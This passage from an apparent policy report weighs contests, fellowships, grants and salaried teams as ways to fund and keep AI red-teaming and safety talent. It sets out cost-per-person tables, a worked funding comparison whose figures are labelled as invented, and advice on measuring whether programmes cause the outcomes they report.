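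Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 contest used AI agents. This suggests that expertise and AI are often complements, though it doesn't show that the agents caused the high rankings. A challenge designer interviewed by Macaulay and colleagues compared banning AI to banning calculators, but worried that younger players were skipping the hours of dull work that build deep understanding.

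### Work that still needs people

People are still better than AI systems at noticing problems they weren't told to look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that red-teamers found that a voice model sometimes imitated its user's voice. GPT-Red is rewarded for reaching a goal that someone has already set, so its reward would not have encouraged it to look for this. People's advantage may shrink if developers learn to reward AI systems for surprising discoveries.

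Judging whether a model's output is harmful often takes knowledge of a field other than red teaming. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) relied on automatic scoring but acknowledges that human evaluation would have been better, because only a specialist can tell whether some outputs are really harmful. A biologist may be more useful for this than a champion jailbreaker. Society also has to decide which requests a model should refuse, and greater skill at attacking models doesn't settle that question.

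Judging how serious a flaw is requires knowing how people use the system. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) that AI is less reliable at finding flaws in how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. Sprague has an obvious interest in human hackers remaining useful, but she also expects routine findings to pay less and wouldn't predict how long people will keep their advantage. ARTEMIS showed the same weakness when it reported minor flaws in one remote-access system and moved on without finding the far more serious one.

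Someone also has to design tests that remain informative. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on one benchmark for exploiting software flaws, but 39% after OpenAI rebuilt it with flaws from the previous three months. The ability to build new tests therefore stays useful longer than the ability to solve existing ones. AI will probably take over some of this work too, since OpenAI made many of GPT-Red's training scenarios by adapting tasks it already had.

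Repair is partly automated where a company can retrain its own model. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and none of the human attacks from the late-2025 contest worked on it. One appeared to work, but a person checked it and found a grading error. Ordinary software is harder to repair this way because a change must fit code that other people maintain. In the university study, people checked and fixed what the agents found, and the surge in AI-assisted bug reports has increased the need for this work.

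### What is likely to keep its value

The evidence is strong that routine attack-finding is losing value quickly. This includes trying variations on known attacks until one works, which is much of what contests reward. A small group of persistent participants made most of the attempts in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, and an automated attacker can be just as persistent. Familiarity with one model's quirks is worth even less, because it can become useless when the next model is released.

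No study has tracked the value of the other skills over time, so predictions about them are inferences. Repairing software, designing tests and judging harm will probably stay useful for longer, since automated attackers create more of this work. A talent for inventing attacks may also remain valuable for some years, but too few people have it to justify large-scale training.

Outsiders may need some attack-finding skill even if machines are better at it. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company, so the public depends on OpenAI's account of what the tool finds. A government or an independent auditor needs people who can run a similar tool, recognise when it has missed something, and tell whether a company's test was too easy.

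But people have usually learned to judge attacks by making many themselves. Macaulay and colleagues argue that a player with this experience notices when a model is confidently wrong, while one who has always relied on AI accepts the mistake. If they are right, beginners still need to practise finding flaws by hand, even though fewer employers will pay them to do it.

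## How could a sponsor spend so that more remains?

A sponsor can pay people for their time instead of for attacks or essays, mainly through mentored fellowships, research grants and salaried testing teams. These cost far more per person than a contest, and the sponsor usually has to choose people before seeing much of their work. But they provide months of steady work, which a contest lasting a few weeks can't.

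### What fellowships cost and what their alumni do

MATS, the programme that Sam Marks joined after the ELK contest, has published the most detail on costs. When it had 60 scholars in a cohort, it estimated that each one cost about $35,000, excluding staff time. In winter 2023–24 it used donations to add a few more scholars at $22,400 each. Its support has since become more generous. For the 12 weeks from January 2027, MATS offers each scholar a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical tracks. The stipend and full computing budget alone come to about $62,000 per scholar.

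Anthropic's four-month fellowship costs roughly $127,000 per fellow, excluding mentors' time. The stipend is $3,850 a week (Built In, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*), and Anthropic adds about $15,000 a month for computing. Apart Research, a non-profit that runs weekend research contests and invites the best entrants into longer programmes, asks donors for only about $5,000 per fellow. Its fellowship is remote and part-time, so people can keep their jobs.

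| Programme | Cost per person | Outcome the organiser reports |
|---|---|---|
| Apart weekend contest | about $42 | 30 job placements from over 5,000 entrants, fellows included |
| Apart fellowship | about $5,000 | 22 papers from 105 fellows |
| MATS | $35,000, probably more now | 80% of alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic Fellows | about $127,000 | over 35% joined Anthropic full time |

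MATS also says 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. No contest has reported results close to these, but fellowships choose their members much more carefully than contests do.

### How much of this did the fellowships cause?

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). People selected from such a large pool would probably have done well elsewhere. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might otherwise have done, 24% said alignment research without a mentor and 13% said alignment research with one. Scholars could give several answers, so between 24% and 37% might have done alignment research anyway.

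Many alumni also don't answer the surveys. Only 46% of those MATS surveyed in 2024 did. Of those who answered, 78% were doing alignment research, although that includes 29% who were working independently. The true share would be 36% if none of the others were still in the field and 90% if all of them were. According to an analysis of a later survey by MATS, successful alumni are more likely to reply, so that survey's results should be read as an upper bound.

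Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, argues that many rejected applicants are very proficient and can't find anything better to do. Kidd thinks the program should be compared with a junior researcher applying for a grant, moving to a research hub and hoping that a mentor replies. If Kidd is right, a place at MATS must make a real difference to some people. Kidd has an interest in that conclusion, but it is easy to test because MATS has records of the applicants it rejected.

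Education researchers have shown how large the error can be. In *Breaking Ties*, Abdulkadiroglu, Angrist and Narita found that New York City's top-graded schools helped their pupils, but by less than a simple comparison suggested. The comparison severely exaggerated the benefit at schools that select their pupils.

### Grants and salaries

There is even less evidence on grants. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a model that compares its Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest about hidden behaviour planted in AI models, with paying researchers directly. The model measures benefit in years of research, adjusted for quality and relevance. Its estimates per $1 million are 390 adjusted years for the contest, 170 for funding a scientist for one year, and 35 for funding a doctoral student for five years.

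The contest does better mainly because it costs about $300 per participant, compared with $500,000 for the scientist. Its advantage also depends on a guess that 2% of the later research by the scientists, professors and students who enter will shift to the contest's topic. If only 1% shifts, the contest could lose up to half its benefit and do about as well as the scientist. A sponsor would also want to find out whether the effects last, but the model assumes a small lasting effect for the contest and none for the grants, whose recipients are assumed to drop the topic as soon as their funding ends.

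A salaried team suits work that has to continue. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used for professional testers, a full-time tester earns about $125,000 a year, so $1 million would pay eight of them for a year before overheads. They can check incoming reports, retest a model after a repair and remember what failed last time. Their work stops when the sponsor stops paying, unless another employer hires them. Salaries are therefore a poor choice for a foundation that plans to end its funding, but the best choice for a sponsor that needs the testing every year, as an AI company does.

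### The case for open contests

Contests are much better than fellowships at reaching people nobody has heard of. Apart gives a figure of $12,500 for an event with at least 300 people, or at most about $42 each. AI Safety México ran two sites for about $35 per attendee, with free venues. A weekend contest in Bogotá drew 33 people and cost $104 per attendee, and 25 of them submitted a report, according to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*. Most were new to the field, and only two of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand had ever published work on AI safety. The $104 excludes unpaid organising, as well as the prizes and judging, which Apart paid for separately.

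People also don't need references or a degree to enter a contest. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) recorded 17.5 hours of work on a successful application to one fellowship, Astra, which also required two references. Someone who spends those hours on a contest entry at least has a piece of work to show. Selectors don't always measure the right thing, either. The 2026 MATS analysis found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. Contest scores might be no better, but they are based on the work itself.

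Sponsors like paying only for results, but this moves the cost of the work to the entrants, most of whom earn nothing from it. People with savings or a flexible job can more easily work unpaid, so a contest favours them even if it has no formal barriers to entry.

### Six design choices

| Design choice | What it is meant to keep | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to repeat the contest | People willing to spend months learning | Untested |
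| Small, graded rewards | Beginners who don't win | Supported by evidence |
| Route into mentored work | The strongest newcomers | Plausible |
| Continued access to models | Independent testers | Plausible |
| Publication rights | Shared knowledge, and proof of skill | Supported by evidence |
| Money for maintenance and repair | Usable tools and finished fixes | Supported by evidence |

The evidence for the three supported choices comes from other fields or from single cases. Nobody has tested any of the six in a controlled trial of an AI safety contest.

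A sponsor could promise in advance to repeat a prize. This would address one complaint about the AI Alignment Prize, whose organisers announced its four rounds one at a time and saw entries fall by three quarters. Such a promise is risky where AI may soon take over the task, so the sponsor could commit to the dates and the money but choose the task later.

The best evidence for rewarding beginners is the Wikipedia experiment with symbolic awards, though cash might work differently. Small payments for minor findings could also bring in more reports than staff can check. A sponsor would be safer starting with public credit and feedback, then paying only for work that meets a fixed standard.

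Apart has built the clearest route from a contest to mentored work. Its best entrants go from a 48-hour event to four to six weeks of planning a project, and some then get a fellowship of four to six months. By design, most entrants leave along the way. The 30 placements are about 0.6% of all entrants, and without a comparison group it is unclear how many would have happened anyway. Apart says that Sami Jawhar joined the evaluator METR largely because of a contest project. But Jawhar already had a background in physics and robotics and had founded several companies, so the contest may have helped METR notice someone who was already employable.

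The route from contest to fellowship also needs its own funder. In 2025 Apart Research warned that its work would stop that June without new money, and staff made up 73% of the budget it was trying to raise. It was still running contests that November, but did not have enough money to take all the qualified applicants. In Bogotá the organiser had to fit all the follow-up around a full-time job. A sponsor who hopes a fellowship will take on a contest's winners should therefore pay for some of the fellowship places before the contest opens.

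Continued access costs less. The sponsor can leave the target model online after the last prize, continue to authorize attacks on it, and give active entrants some free computing. For dangerous subjects, it could limit access to people it has already vetted. Access alone may not keep people interested, though.

When participants have the right to publish their work, other people can learn from it, as happened with the Netflix Prize and still happens among bug hunters. Publishing probably helps participants' careers too. In the 2024 MATS survey, 38% of alumni said the programme gave them evidence of their ability that employers could recognise. Delaying publication by 90 days, as Longpre and colleagues proposed, would protect most targets while their owners repair them.

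The results of the AI Cyber Challenge support setting aside money for maintenance. Most of its systems were hard for outsiders to run after the competition, but the teams kept finding real flaws while DARPA paid them to. The reserve should also cover triage and repair, the work that overwhelmed curl's maintainers.

### A million dollars, spent two ways

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a contest costs $250 per newcomer, including prizes and staff. One sponsor spends $1 million on a single contest and reaches 4,000 newcomers. Another spends $300,000 on a contest that reaches 1,200 newcomers, then $700,000 on $50,000 fellowships for the 14 strongest. Two years later, 60% of the fellows, or 8.4 people on average, are still doing safety work. For now, assume that none of them would have stayed without the fellowship.

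The result depends on how many ordinary newcomers are still active after two years.

| Newcomers still active | Single contest | Contest and fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 people, $25,000 each | about 20 people, $49,000 each |
| 0.3% | 12 people, $83,000 each | 12 people, $83,000 each |
| 0.1% | 4 people, $250,000 each | about 10 people, $104,000 each |

The plans tie if 0.3% of newcomers are still active after two years, because the larger contest's extra 2,800 newcomers then produce 8.4 active people, the same number as the fellowships. The larger contest is cheaper per active person only if the rate is higher than that. No AI contest has published a two-year rate. Apart's figure of 0.6% is above 0.3%, but it counts people who had fellowships, so the rate for a contest alone would presumably be lower.

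Accounting for selection also favours the single contest. If a quarter of the fellows who stayed would have done so anyway, the 0.3% already includes them, and the second plan's fellowships add only 6.3 people. The plan's total falls to about 10 people, and its cost rises to about $101,000 per person.

Counting hours instead of people changes the answer much more. Suppose a former contestant who is still active spends four hours a week on safety and a former fellow spends 40. Even at the 1% rate, and again assuming that no fellow would have stayed anyway, the single contest leaves 160 hours of safety work a week and the mixed plan leaves 384. The single contest would need to keep 3% of its newcomers to match the mixed plan. A sponsor who wants many part-time testers, for example to try each new model as it comes out, should prefer the large contest unless very few people stay. A sponsor who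 wants full-time researchers should almost certainly pay for fellowships.

### How to measure the result

The sponsor should fix the list of entrants before announcing any winners, so that later successes can't affect who is on it. The list should include everyone who made at least one attempt, with their score, earlier experience in AI safety and permission to contact them later.

The sponsor should survey entrants 6, 12 and 24 months after the last payout. Each survey should ask how many hours of safety work they did in the past month, who paid for it, and what they would be doing if they had never entered. Everyone who responds should get the same small payment, whatever they say. At $10 per response, three surveys of 1,200 people would cost at most $36,000, less than one fellowship in the example. For people who don't reply, the sponsor can check publications, code and employers' staff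 pages.

The sponsor can then compare narrow winners with narrow losers. A good model is *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024), which used test-score cut-offs at all 35 public universities in Texas. It found that barely admitted applicants were 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree than barely rejected ones, and eventually earned 8% more.

Fellowships rarely have such a clean cut-off. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* covers applicants who reached the last stage of its main technical track. Offers went to 19% of those in the lowest tenth by application score and 38% of those in the highest tenth, but the rate rose and fell in between. The score therefore can't serve as the cut-off, but a sponsor might be able to compare people on the waiting list with those who received offers. In 2026, MATS had 63 people on its waiting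 list and about 120 with offers. With groups of that size, a difference in later careers would have to be about 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, and pooling three of that size would lower the threshold to about nine points. Comparing only the people closest to the cut-off would be fairer, but the groups would be smaller.

Drawing lots among the borderline applicants would be better still, and the programme might lose little by it. Application records explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated the people they took. Those figures understate how well selection works, because rejected applicants weren't rated, but they suggest that the ranking near the cutoff is already partly luck.

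The sponsor should track tools and data separately, on the same dates. It should record how many projects outside its own staff and the original team have used each one in the past six months, and how many reported flaws have been fixed. Downloads are a poor substitute because a person can download a tool and never get it to work. On each date, an outsider should also try to install every tool on an ordinary computer. This would take a day or two, and it would probably have exposed the problems with the cyber challenge's systems while their teams still had DARPA money to fix them.
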